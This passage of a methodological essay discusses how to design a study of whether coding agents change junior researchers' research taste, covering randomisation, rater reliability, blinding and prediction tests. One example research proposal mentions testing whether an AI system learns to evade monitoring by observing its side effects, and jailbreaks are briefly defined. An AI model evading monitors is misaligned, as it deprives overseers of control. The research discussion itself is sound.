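Complete logs would give researchers the two rates of use they need to correct for dilution, though logging does not stop anyone from using an agent. When METR (2026) tried to estimate time savings from the transcripts of seven of its technical staff, it had a month of records from Claude Code and none from other agents or chat tools. Fellows who break a rule will probably do so in a tool that nobody logs. If the logs showed 20% use in the hands-on arm when the truth was 40%, researchers would divide 0.15 by 0.7 instead of 0.5 and report an effect of 0.21 instead of 0.3. Even complete logs would not justify comparing heavy users with light users, because of selection.

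Paying participants to keep to their assigned way of working preserves the original comparison and may persuade some people to join who would otherwise refuse. The study then estimates the effect of agents among people who will accept either arm for that pay. METR cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50 between the two trials and thinks this contributed to the refusals, although it puts more weight on developers' rising expectations of AI. Paying the extra $100 an hour for a 480-hour fellowship would cost $48,000 per person. A smaller bonus for compliance might be enough. Both arms should get it, because otherwise they would differ in income as well as in their use of agents.

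### Randomising the price of help

Researchers can also drop the ban and randomise something that makes AI use more or less likely, such as a reminder, a training session or a price. This is called an encouragement design. Researchers then measure how much the encouragement changed AI use and how much it changed learning. Dividing the change in learning by the change in AI use estimates the effect of AI use on learning among people who responded to the encouragement.

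*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomised the price of help with logic puzzles. In each puzzle, participants used five clues to put six objects in order. They solved puzzles for about 8 minutes without help, for 20 minutes under their assigned condition, and then without help again. One group had no AI in the middle phase. The other two could ask a simulated assistant to reveal the correct position of one object. A solved puzzle earned one point, worth 15 cents, and each request cost 0.1 points in the low-cost group and 0.18 in the high-cost group, a difference of about one cent.

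| Group | People | Average requests | Improvement, in correct objects per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42 | none | 1.95 |
| High-cost AI | 39 | 3.33 | 1.66 |
| Low-cost AI | 43 | 6.67 | 1.32 |

On average, the low-cost group improved less than the high-cost group, as the hands-on camp would expect. In the last phase, all three groups placed about the same number of objects correctly, but the low-cost group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 87 for the high-cost group and 92 for the group without AI.

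The evidence that price changed behaviour is weak, however. Wu and colleagues call the difference in requests significant, but they used a one-sided test at the 10% level (*t* = 1.48), and the difference would not be significant at the usual 5% level. Of the 82 people who could ask for help, 33 never did. Dividing the difference in improvement between the two AI groups (−0.34) by the difference in requests (3.34) suggests that each extra request reduced a person's improvement by about 0.1 correct objects per minute. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference in requests runs from roughly −1 to 8, so the price may have had no effect on requests. Because the estimate divides by a difference that might be zero, the true effect per request could be almost any size.

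The division also assumes that price affects learning only through the number of requests. That seems doubtful, because someone who has to pay may think longer before asking. In Wu and colleagues' statistical model, people who spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking for help improved more, while the number of requests made no difference once the model accounted for starting ability. Nobody assigned people their time alone, so this is only an association. If working alone first does cause more improvement, a fellowship would need to record when juniors ask an agent for help as well as how often.

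In a fellowship version, everyone could use agents. A random half would get unlimited credit, and the rest would get a fixed allowance and keep whatever they didn't spend. The main advantage is that juniors who would refuse a ban could still join. But the allowance would barely affect fellows who are happy to buy their own subscription or who prefer to write their own code, so the estimate would describe only fellows whose agent use depended on the allowance. If the allowance lowered agent use from 90% to 65%, a true effect of 0.3 would appear as 0.075, and each arm would need about 2,800 people. A much stricter allowance would reduce that number, but it would feel more like a ban and drive away the kind of people who refused to join METR's second trial.

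## Graduate students' research proposals rated over a year

To compare the two groups of juniors, the study needs a measure that can detect changes in their judgment. The closest precedent comes from graduate schools. In *Graduate Students' Teaching Experiences Improve Their Methodological Research Skills*, Feldon, Peugh and colleagues (2011) followed 95 science, engineering and mathematics students in the first three years of their programmes at three universities in the eastern United States. Forty-nine both taught and did research, and 46 only did research. Each student wrote a research proposal in early autumn and submitted a revised version in late spring.

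The researchers expected teaching to help because it gives graduate students more decisions to make. Someone who helps undergraduates plan experiments has to frame hypotheses and check designs for many problems. A research assistant often works on a few similar projects where the head of the lab has already chosen the questions and methods. If making decisions builds judgment, this is mildly encouraging for BlueDot, since juniors who delegate their coding could spend the time deciding what to run next. But teachers also have to explain their reasoning aloud to their students, which a junior working with an agent may never have to do.

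### How the raters scored the proposals

The raters used a rubric with ten criteria. For each one, a proposal got 0 if the element was absent and 1, 2 or 3 for novice, intermediate or proficient work. Students knew the criteria before they started writing. Timmerman, Feldon and colleagues, in *Performance-based assessment of graduate student research skills*, a report from the same project, describe the criteria in full. They fit the three parts of research taste roughly as follows:

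| Part of taste | Criteria | What earned a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing problems | Context; use of earlier research | A clear reason why the question matters; an account of what the field knows and what is missing |
| Designing experiments | Testable hypotheses; validity and reliability; experimental design; choice of data | Predictions that separate rival explanations; proper controls and sample sizes; a plan likely to answer the question |
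| Drawing conclusions | Data analysis; conclusions; limitations | Suitable statistics; a clear argument from results to conclusions; attention to other explanations |
| None directly | Presentation of data | Clear tables and graphs |

At least two raters with graduate degrees in relevant subjects scored each proposal. Before they discussed their scores, their agreement ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the criterion. At 0.6, about 40% of the variation in a single rater's scores comes from the raters rather than the proposals. They then discussed each disagreement until they settled on one score, but a confident rater can persuade the others in such discussions. In a later study, the team avoided this problem by averaging independent scores.

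Raters can also agree about a proposal without reliably measuring the student who wrote it. Each student proposed one project and might have done better or worse on another topic. A fellowship would learn more about each person by setting several short problems than by asking for one long proposal.

Feldon and colleagues don't say in their article whether the raters knew which students taught, or whether a proposal came from autumn or spring. Timmerman and colleagues report that the raters did not know the students' identities, research experience, institutions or mentors, but their list doesn't include teaching duties or dates. If raters could recognise the spring versions, they might have expected improvement and scored them generously, which would exaggerate growth in both groups without necessarily creating a gap between them. It would be worse if raters knew who taught, because that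 could create the gap directly. A fellowship can easily avoid both problems by removing names, arms and dates and shuffling the first and last tests together before anyone rates them.

### The gains from teaching

The students who taught finished 0.27 points higher on testable hypotheses (*p* = 0.006) and 0.32 points higher on experimental design (*p* = 0.002). These figures adjust for the students' first scores, earlier research experience and results on two tests of scientific reasoning. Feldon and colleagues had predicted greater improvement on all ten criteria but found it on two. A cautious correction for ten comparisons requires *p* < 0.005 for each, and only experimental design meets that threshold.

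The researchers argue that better writing can't explain the gains, because it would have raised the other scores too. That seems right, but there could be other explanations. For instance, students could get feedback from anyone outside the research team during the year, and some supervisors may have fixed the design themselves.

The article gives two sets of effect sizes. In the text, *d* is 0.40 for hypotheses and 0.48 for design, while the figure captions give 0.58 and 0.63. The two sets probably divide the same gaps by different standard deviations. For hypotheses, the gap of 0.27 implies a standard deviation of about 0.68 in the text and 0.47 in the caption. The captions probably use a spread adjusted for first scores and experience, which is smaller because it excludes the variation those two can predict. The effect sizes in the text are safer for planning a study because they compare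 the gap with the full spread of scores among students.

Later evidence on teaching is consistent with these results but weaker, because it doesn't measure research skill directly. Shortlidge and Eddy (2018), in *The trade-off between graduate student research and teaching*, surveyed doctoral students in the life sciences across the United States. Those who had invested time in learning to teach were no less confident about research than other students and had published no less.

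### What adjusting for a first score can do

Nobody decided by chance which of the 95 students would teach, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Baseline adjustment tries to correct for this by comparing people who began with similar scores. In its simplest form:

adjusted gap = gap in final scores − *b* × gap in first scores

Here *b* is how many more points people finish with, on average, for each extra point they started with, compared with others in their own group.

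Suppose a fellowship lets its members choose whether to use agents, and those who choose them start out 10 points better on a test of taste. Everyone then improves by 12 points, so the agents make no difference and their users are still 10 points ahead. With a perfect test, *b* would be 1 and the adjusted gap would correctly be 10 − 10 = 0. But if the test has a reliability of 0.7, 30% of the variation in scores within each group is noise, and someone who scores one point above their group's average is really only about 0.7 points above it. *b* is then 0.7, and the adjusted gap is 10 − 7 = 3 points. If the standard deviation is 10, this is a spurious effect of *d* = 0.3.

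Subtracting each person's first score from their last would give the right answer here, but not when people who start ahead also learn faster. Feldon, Maher and colleagues (2016), in *Cumulative Advantage in the Skill Development of STEM Graduate Students*, looked for this pattern in the same 95 students. They compared the 36 who started strong with the 39 who started weak, leaving out the 20 in between. Even after adjustment for first scores, the strong starters finished higher on all ten criteria, with effect sizes from 0.54 to 1.01.

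The strong starters may have learned faster. In interviews, they more often described advisers who expected them to work things out alone. Or the first scores may have captured only part of their initial advantage. In either case, the adjustment left gaps of 0.89 on hypotheses and 0.96 on design, larger than both sets of effect sizes for teaching. If departments tended to give teaching posts to somewhat stronger students, that could explain part of the apparent benefit of teaching. The adjustment also can't account for unmeasured differences, such as patience.

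A first test is still useful in a randomised study because adjusting for its scores removes some of the spread among individuals, which makes a real effect easier to detect. Noise in those scores no longer biases the comparison, since randomisation makes the arms alike on average. If the two sets of effect sizes differ for the reason suggested above, adjustment removed roughly half of the variance in the students' final scores. The same reduction would cut the number of people needed to detect *d* = 0.3 from 175 per arm to between 85 and 100. The reduction in a fellowship should be smaller, because scores on a fresh set of problems would be harder to predict. The students were revising the same proposal, which ties their second score closely to their first.

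### Boot camps with no detectable benefit

The group later used a version of the rubric to study short training courses. In *Null effects of boot camps and short-format training for PhD students* (2017), Feldon, Jeong and colleagues followed 294 doctoral students in the life sciences at 53 American institutions through their first two years. Forty-eight of them had attended either a boot camp, which typically lasts two days to two weeks, or a summer bridge programme of four to eight weeks. The longer programmes are almost as long as a fellowship.

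Students submitted samples of their own writing from before the doctorate and from the end of each year. Two experts scored each sample independently without knowing whose it was, and their agreement ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 across the skills. The researchers also collected publication counts and surveyed students about their confidence, relationships with advisers and sense of belonging.

The researchers made 115 comparisons between students who had attended the courses and students who had not. Two had *p*-values below 0.05, or four when they adjusted for more background characteristics, and all of these favoured the students who had not attended. Chance alone would produce about six such results in 115 independent tests, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Even on the skills the courses taught most often, such as data analysis and experimental design,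 the groups did not differ detectably.

This is good evidence against large benefits, but the study might well have missed a modest one, such as a course producing a gain of *d* = 0.3. With 48 people in one group and 246 in the other, the 95% confidence interval for *d* extends about 0.3 in each direction, and further where writing samples were missing.

The Carpentries, an organisation that runs two-day workshops on coding and data skills, published a reply, *When Do Workshops Work?*, in which Word first objects that the study lumped together courses with different aims. The objection holds, because only 22 of the 48 students reported training in experimental design. If that training improved their designs by *d* = 0.4 and the other courses did nothing for design, the average benefit among all 48 would be 0.18, and the study would have had about a one in five chance of detecting it. David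 Martin, a bioinformatics lecturer, also pointed out on a mailing list that the study's paper contains no power analysis, a calculation of how large an effect the study could be expected to find.

Word also points out that doctoral students later take courses covering some of the same material, so students who skipped the boot camp could catch up. This is a good reason not to apply the result to people who will get no further training. It is a weaker defence of the boot camps themselves, because a university that pays for one presumably wants its students to be better off two years later. The possibility of catching up is also a reason to test people in a fellowship both at the end and some time afterwards, to distinguish an advantage that fades from one that never existed.

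Other parts of the reply are less convincing. Word suggests that volunteers may be unusually motivated, but if motivated students attended the boot camps, that should have made the boot camps look better. Word also worries that answering surveys for two years might affect students' development, but both groups answered them.

Word cites a survey of 530 past participants as evidence that workshops succeed. 77% of them reported more confidence with the tools they had been taught, but the survey had no comparison group. Word reasonably argues that self-reports are suitable for outcomes such as confidence and daily habits. However, Feldon and colleagues also asked their students to rate their own research abilities, and found no reliable difference there either.

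A mentor's opinion would not easily replace a test. Feldon, Maher and colleagues (2014) found in *Faculty mentors', graduate students', and performance-based assessments of students' research skill development* that students and their mentors usually disagreed about the student's strengths and weaknesses.

Martin also questioned whether students really write their proposals alone, a doubt that has become more serious since. The 2017 study accepted only single-author work and ran it through plagiarism software, which looks for copied text and would not catch a proposal that an AI system wrote from scratch at a student's request. A fellowship that wants an unaided proposal therefore has to supervise people while they write it, which limits the writing time to hours rather than months.

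### Growth in method and the importance of the question

The proposals did improve over a year, but only on some criteria. Timmerman and colleagues compared the autumn and spring scores of 100 students from the 2011 project. The 51 with at most two semesters of research experience improved on context, use of earlier research, hypotheses and data analysis. The 49 with more experience improved on data analysis and conclusions. Chance would produce about one such improvement in 20 comparisons, and there were six. Neither group improved detectably on experimental design, the criterion closest to the judgment that coding agents might change.

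Some of the improvement may be in the document rather than in the student's skill. Redrafting and a supervisor's comments improve a proposal even if the student would plan the next project no better than the last. Feldon, Litson and colleagues, in *Postdocs' Lab Engagement Predicts Trajectories of Ph.D. Students' Skill Development*, mostly avoided this problem by collecting recent writing every year for four years from the students in the boot camp study. Only about 35% improved steadily, and roughly half stayed level or declined slightly. Those figures are uncertain because 31% of the scores were missing in the first year and as many as 57% by the fourth. They still suggest that growth is much harder to see when students aren't revising the same text.

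That is a warning for a three-month programme. If people's proposals change very little in either arm over three months, there won't be much difference between the arms to find. Little average improvement wouldn't by itself prevent a randomised study from detecting a difference, because the study only has to compare its arms.

The rubric also only partly tests interpretation. Most students had no results yet, so they explained what their expected data would mean. Drawing sensible conclusions from expected data is easier than noticing that a real result looks wrong, so a test for juniors should give them real results.

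Problem choice gets even less attention. Only the context criterion deals directly with importance, and students earn marks on it by explaining why their question matters, so a persuasive case for a minor question can earn full marks. A junior who proposes another slight change to a reinforcement learning algorithm, with a testable hypothesis, careful controls and the right statistics, could score 3 on nearly every criterion, even if, as in Allshire's example, a better simulator would help far more. Another junior with a rough plan for improving the simulator might score lower.

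So a rubric like this one could show whether agents help or harm juniors' grasp of method, but it would miss a change in which problems juniors choose. Raters could score importance separately, but experts agree far less about which proposals are worth doing than these raters did about whether a proposal had proper controls.

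## How far experts agree when they rate AI safety proposals

*TASTE* ("The AI Safety Taste Evaluation"; Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can judge research proposals by comparing their opinions with those of experts. Experienced researchers who read the same proposals alone agreed barely more often than chance. A fellowship that scores its juniors' proposals would face the same problem.

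### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the proposals. Baig and colleagues started from 93 proposals that professional researchers had pitched to Anthropic's fellows. The model inferred questions that might have prompted them, and Baig and colleagues added some questions of their own. For each of 45 questions, the model then wrote three new proposals of roughly 280 words. One proposal was to test whether an AI system gets better at evading monitoring when it can observe the monitoring's side effects, such as delays.

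The ten raters had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, and four of them rated each proposal. An overall score of 1 meant a typical AI-written idea, 3 meant something a fellow might pitch over lunch, and 5 meant the work of an experienced full-time researcher. Raters also reported their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements within each pair, and revised their scores.

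Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing one rater's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the two people in the other pair. This is a better test than comparing discussion partners, who may have persuaded each other. Guessing would give 50% agreement.

| Judgments on proposals for the same question | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All | 53% | 49% |
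| Weak confidence | 56% | 46% |
| Medium confidence | 49% | 42% |
| Strong confidence | 59% | 68% |
| Strong confidence and a gap of two points or more | 46% | 83% |

The paper's main result, the rise from 53% to 68%, combines the effect of discussion with the effect of dropping the less confident judgments. Discussion alone did not raise agreement across the full set, though it may have helped raters recognise which of their opinions were solid. When Baig and colleagues averaged each confident rater's first score with their partner's, agreement was only 57%, and they conclude that discussion adds something that averaging does not. They may be right, but the 59% and 68% come from 70 and 58 comparisons, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The 83% is 15 out of 18, with a 95% confidence interval from about 61% to 94%.

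Keeping only the clearest cases makes sense for a benchmark, but a study of juniors has to score every junior's proposal. Only about a fifth of the comparisons after discussion came from strongly confident raters, so filtering by confidence would remove most of the participants. It could also undo the randomisation. If agent-arm juniors tended to propose familiar kinds of experiment, raters might feel surer about them, and the filter would keep more of that arm. The figures that apply to a fellowship are therefore 53% and 49%.

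### Why the raters disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause.

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One rater misread the proposal | 17% |
| One rater did not know about earlier work | 9% |
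| Both raters found the text confusing | 6% |
| Raters were unsure how far a proposal answered its question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Better procedure, such as giving raters more time and a list of relevant papers, could probably prevent many of the disagreements in the third to sixth rows, which add up to 37%. The disagreements in the first two rows, at 44%, are harder to prevent. In one discussion, a rater favoured a simple check of whether jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) leave detectable traces, because it seemed a sensible first step. Her partner thought the idea lacked novelty. They understood each other's views but barely changed their rankings.

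A study could remove disagreements about how much each criterion matters by fixing the weights in advance, for example by counting importance twice as much as novelty. But the score would then partly measure whether a junior shares the priorities of whoever wrote the rubric. Fixed weights also would not resolve disagreements about how an experiment will turn out, since often only running it can show who was right.

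In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one reader calculated that raters spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. The complaint is fair, but more time may not help much. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), 79 researchers reviewed ideas in natural language processing and spent an average of 32 minutes on each, although the ideas were also about four times as long as the proposals in *TASTE*.

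Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to pick out the best and worst quarters of the ideas, then checked how often the other half agreed. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, even though the best and worst quarters should be the easiest to tell apart. By the same measure, agreement was 66.0% among reviewers at NeurIPS 2021 and 71.9% for papers about language models at ICLR 2024, both large machine learning conferences. Conference reviewers read finished papers, and seeing the results probably increases agreement more than extra time with a proposal would.

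### From agreement to reliability

A percentage of agreement doesn't directly show how many raters a study needs. For that, it helps to convert the percentage into a correlation between two raters' scores. If the scores are normally distributed and *P* is the chance that two raters prefer the same proposal out of two, then:

*r* = sin(π(*P* − 1/2))

Agreement of 50% corresponds to a correlation of 0, and agreement of 100% to a correlation of 1. The 53% from the first round gives sin(0.03π), or about 0.09, and the 68% gives about 0.54. These are approximations, because the raters used a five-point scale and Baig and colleagues left out ties. The 0.54 also describes only the judgments that passed the filter. Converting the 83% would be misleading, because it covers only pairs that one rater scored two points apart, and even weakly correlated raters agree more often on such pairs.

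The low correlation is uncertain. The 53% comes from 328 comparisons without ties, so the true rate could be between about 48% and 58%, which puts *r* between −0.08 and 0.26. The real range is wider because the same ten people made all the comparisons.

Averaging several raters makes a score more reliable, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability for *k* raters:

reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

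A share *r* of the variation in one rater's scores reflects something all the raters see, and averaging doesn't change it. The remaining 1 − *r* is specific to that rater, and averaging over *k* raters shrinks it to (1 − *r*)/*k*. With four raters and *r* = 0.10, the reliability is 0.4/1.3, or about 0.31, so more than two thirds of the variation in the averaged scores is still noise.

| Raters per proposal | *r* = 0.10 | *r* = 0.30 | *r* = 0.54 |
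|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

At *r* = 0.10, reaching a reliability of 0.7 takes 21 raters. Disagreement between raters doesn't favour either arm, but it makes real differences harder to detect. It multiplies the effect size by the square root of the reliability, so with four raters a true effect of 0.3 would appear as about 0.17, and each arm would need about three times as many people as it would with perfectly reliable ratings.

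A fellowship with a limited budget should probably spend it on more raters and skip the discussions. In *TASTE*, each rater spent about six minutes reading a proposal and four minutes discussing it, so four raters took 40 minutes in total. In the same time, almost seven people could read the proposal alone, which at *r* = 0.10 would raise the reliability from 0.31 to about 0.43. The reliability formula also fits independent readers better, because raters who have just discussed a proposal no longer make separate errors.

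Raters also differ in how harshly they score. This doesn't affect the percentages above, which depend only on which proposal each person preferred, but it matters when different raters score different juniors. Si and colleagues gave every reviewer at least one human idea and one AI idea, and one of their analyses compared the two within each reviewer. A fellowship could give each rater the same number of proposals from each arm, so that a harsh rater lowers both averages equally.

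Ratings of juniors' proposals could well be more reliable than those in *TASTE*, where the proposals were fairly uniform. Raters can't agree on which proposal is better if there is little difference to see. One model wrote all 135 proposals. It generated 80 for each question, automated filtering and a curating agent cut these to three, and the model then polished those three. Of the overall scores, 72% were 2 or 3.

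If differences in quality contribute 1 unit of variance to one rater's scores and noise contributes 9, *r* = 0.10. If juniors' proposals are spread twice as widely in quality, the variance from quality becomes 4, because variance is the square of the spread. *r* then rises to 4/13, or 0.31, and four raters together reach a reliability of 0.64. Feldon and colleagues' raters, who scored real students, agreed much better still, though mostly on elements of method.

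The improvement may not be so large. Fellowships are selective, which makes their members more alike. Si and colleagues' pool also mixed AI ideas with ideas from 49 human researchers, and agreement was still low. Most of those researchers thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of ideas they had worked on. A junior who writes one proposal in a supervised session will probably also produce a fairly ordinary idea. A pilot with a few dozen juniors' proposals would give a better estimate of *r* than these arguments.

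### Hiding which arm wrote a proposal

The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that raters' errors are independent. If all the raters are impressed by smooth writing, averaging their scores doesn't remove the error, and their shared bias looks like genuine agreement. In a study of coding agents, this could create a false difference between the arms, because AI help makes proposals smoother. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), a benchmark that compares AI proposals with papers published the following year, experts rated both without knowing which was which. The AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success.

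The text of a proposal can reveal which study arm it came from, even with names, dates and arm labels removed. To prevent this, Si and colleagues had human writers and the AI system work from the same topic descriptions and fill in the same template, from problem statement to fallback plan. A language model then rewrote every idea in one style, and Si checked by hand that the human ideas had kept their content. In a small test, experts trying to tell the AI ideas from the human ones were right 50% of the time.

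Their template did not equalise length. The AI ideas averaged 1,186 words and the human ideas 902, and a longer proposal can look more thorough. A strict word limit would fix that. Restyling can also improve a proposal's content, which matters more for juniors. If a junior writes "compare with a suitable baseline" and the model turns this into a specific, well-chosen baseline, the junior gets credit for the model's judgment. Someone who doesn't know which arm each proposal came from should compare the rewritten version with the original and restore any vague or wrong wording that the model fixed.

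Forcing proposals into one style can also change which ideas people can express. In a side project comparing human and AI proposals, Baig and colleagues worried that their style rules had favoured the AI by limiting the kinds of ideas that would fit. They found no difference when they removed the rules they suspected, but agreement in that exercise was about 50%, so it was very unlikely to detect a difference.

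If both arms write their proposals under supervision without AI, neither arm's proposals will have AI polish. Supervision is necessary because readers don't reliably notice AI writing. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written proposals, the best of 40, in the selection round for Anthropic's fellowship. One came last and the other 37th out of 74, and nobody identified either as AI-written.

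Even a proposal written without the agent may reveal which arm the junior was in. After three months with an agent, a junior may have picked up the headings and phrases it often uses, which restyling can remove. The content is harder to disguise, because a junior from the agent arm may casually propose training 200 small models, and no editor can take that out without changing the design. Raters should guess the arm after they have scored each proposal. If they are right about half the time, the blinding worked. If they do much better, the researchers should check whether raters scored proposals differently when they guessed "agent".

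### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

Raters can agree and still be wrong about which projects will succeed. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested this with ideas from the earlier study. They randomly assigned an idea to each of 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying it out and then wrote a short paper. The researchers could change details such as datasets but had to keep the proposed method. New reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the results on the same ten-point scales.

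| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. They also finished lower on all four, though with only 43 projects, chance could explain the final gap. The AI ideas in this study had started about half a point higher on effectiveness than AI ideas in the full pool, and unusually high scores tend to drop when new people score the same ideas. This probably explains some of the fall, but it can't explain most of a 1.9-point drop.

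Reviewers who saw only the ideas had often assumed that the method would work, and they were drawn to plans that were too expensive to carry out. They praised one AI idea for proposing a study with native speakers of several languages. The researcher who carried it out used a language model instead, and a later reviewer marked the paper down for having no human evaluation. Another AI idea relied on a dataset that did not exist. In the earlier study, reviewers' overall scores correlated at 0.85 with excitement and only 0.10 with feasibility.

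This could bias a comparison between the arms. Suppose debugging teaches hands-on juniors how easily experiments go wrong, and they respond by proposing smaller projects they can finish. Raters who reward excitement would give those proposals lower scores, penalizing the judgment the study is meant to detect. Raters should therefore score feasibility separately, and the researchers should decide in advance how much it counts.

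An idea's overall score before the work was done was barely correlated with its score afterwards (0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas). With only 19 and 24 ideas, these figures are compatible with a moderate positive relationship, and noise in both sets of scores would weaken any real one. If the first scores had a reliability of 0.3 and the second 0.6, even reviewers who judged exactly the right quality would produce a correlation of only about 0.42. Si and colleagues' result doesn't support using expert ratings as the only measure of problem choice, though it doesn't prove that the ratings are worthless.

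Carrying out every junior's proposal would be a better test, but expensive. Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or roughly $2,700 per idea. At that rate, 40 juniors' proposals would cost more than $100,000 before computing and reviews. Coding agents could probably do some of this work now, at least for small projects like Si and colleagues', which all concerned ways of prompting language models. It would be cheaper to carry out a random sample of proposals from each arm and check whether ratings fall more in one arm than in the other.

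### AI models as raters

Using models to rate proposals would be far cheaper than using 16 experts for each one. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models on 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a single rater who was strongly confident had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the rater's preference in 60% of pairs, and the worst agreed in 41%. The margin of error was about 10 percentage points either way, so even the best result was barely distinguishable from guessing.

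Baig and colleagues estimate that human experts reach 77% on the same pairs. A reader on LessWrong objected that the humans had discussed their judgments and the models hadn't. One of the researchers agreed it would be fairer to say that models do worse than two people after a discussion. Experts working alone might not have beaten Fable 5 by much, and newer models may do better than it did.

Fable 5 was right 69% of the time when the two proposals answered different questions, but only 31% of the time when they answered the same question. That is worse than guessing, though there were just 18 same-question pairs. The model seems to have rewarded proposals for answering the question closely, although it was instructed to ignore that. Hiding the question raised its score to 47%. The same-question result matters most for a fellowship, because if everyone is set the same problem, every comparison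 will be of this kind.

How well a model judges papers is a poor guide to how well it judges research ideas. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, Si and colleagues' best model picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time, but it agreed with human reviewers on research ideas only 53.3% of the time. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) also cites evidence that model-written reviews concentrate on technical validity and give novelty less attention than experts do. If such models rated the juniors' proposals, they would reward sound method and could miss an improvement in the problems juniors choose.

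Running the same model 20 times wouldn't fix this, because the Spearman–Brown formula relies on different people making different mistakes, and repeated runs of one model mostly repeat the same ones. Si and colleagues warn that a model can be more consistent than human reviewers and still rely on misleading cues. If juniors in the agent arm have learned to write the kind of proposal that models produce, a model's consistent bias towards such proposals could favour that arm in every comparison.

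Models could still help the human raters by listing earlier papers on each topic and pointing out passages that a rater's comments seem to misread. Ignorance of earlier work and misreading together caused about a quarter of the disagreements in *TASTE*.

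## Predicting experiment results as a test of taste

Experts disagree about proposals partly because nobody knows yet how the experiments will turn out. A study can avoid this problem by using completed experiments. Juniors read what the researchers did, without seeing the results, and predict what happened. Each prediction is then right or wrong, so the study needs no raters.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) built a test like this from conference papers. The task was to predict which of two methods compared in the same paper, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model, did better on most of that paper's benchmarks. Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing, five for each of five topics, judged 45 difficult pairs and spent about nine minutes on each. Their majority vote was right on 22 of the 45, or 48.9%. Wen and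 colleagues also trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search for papers. It got 29 of the 45 right, or 64.4%.

Counting only the best expert on each topic raises human accuracy to 60.0%, but this isn't evidence of skill, because Wen and colleagues identified the best experts by their scores on these same pairs. If five people guess on nine pairs, the highest scorer will get about 69% right on average.

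A test on which experts score near chance can't measure a junior's progress. A junior who learned everything those experts know would still score about 50%, the same as one who learned nothing. A tie between the two arms would then be no evidence about how coding agents affect juniors' taste.

The outcomes were partly predictable, though. The trained model was right 77% of the time on the full set of 1,585 pairs and 63.6% of the time on 35 unpublished projects, so the descriptions contained useful information that the experts missed or misread. In particular, people often chose the more mathematically complex method in pairs where it lost.

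Researchers beat chance on some prediction tests. In *ArchitectureIQ* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2026), ten machine learning researchers answered 50 questions each. Each question described an artificial dataset and three recipes for training a small neural network on it, and asked which recipe would work best. Guessing would score 33%. The researchers averaged 51% and the best scored 66%, so a junior would have room to improve.

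But these questions cover a narrow kind of knowledge, and a junior could cram for them. A small decision tree based mainly on learning rates and optimizer choice (the optimizer is the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights) reached 62% accuracy. When Ren and colleagues gave GPT-4o up to 20 rules of thumb, its accuracy rose from 53% to 68%. Hands-on juniors who had spent weeks adjusting learning rates might also do well for reasons that have little to do with their judgment in other areas.

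### Finding experiments with trustworthy answers

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader template for a test. Three AI models proposed and carried out 288 changes to working solutions for eight past machine learning competitions. One change added a second model to a text classifier and averaged the two sets of predictions, which cut the error measure from 0.432 to 0.361. Five AI models then predicted the effect of each change from the code and its current score. Across the 269 changes analysed, the best model, Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time. Its predictions had an *R*² of 0.49, meaning that the actual outcomes account for about half of the variation in the predictions. No people took this test, so a pilot would have to establish how well juniors and experts do.

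Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the ideas to be changes that would make the score worse. Otherwise, someone could do well by always predicting an improvement. In *Predictive Credit* (2026), forecasts got the direction right 58.6% of the time, but always answering "improvement" would have scored 57.7%. In AI safety the imbalance can run the other way. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) asks whether training a model on a given dataset will produce a particular kind of misalignment. This happened in about 22% of cases, so always answering "no" would be right about 78% of the time. A fellowship could use cases like these if it included equal numbers of each outcome. If it asks for bad ideas instead, some of them may be easy to spot even when they are meant to be plausible.

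An item's answer also needs to stay the same if the experiment is repeated. Suppose method A is truly 1 point better than method B, and scores for each method vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. If researchers run each method once, B will score higher about 24% of the time. Averaging five runs of each lowers that to about 6%, and averaging ten lowers it to about 1%.

Wrong answers in the key do more damage than they might seem to. If a share *e* of the key is wrong, then:

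measured difference in accuracy = true difference × (1 − 2*e*)

With *e* = 0.24, a perfect judge would score 76%, and a real 10-point gap between two juniors would appear as about 5 points.

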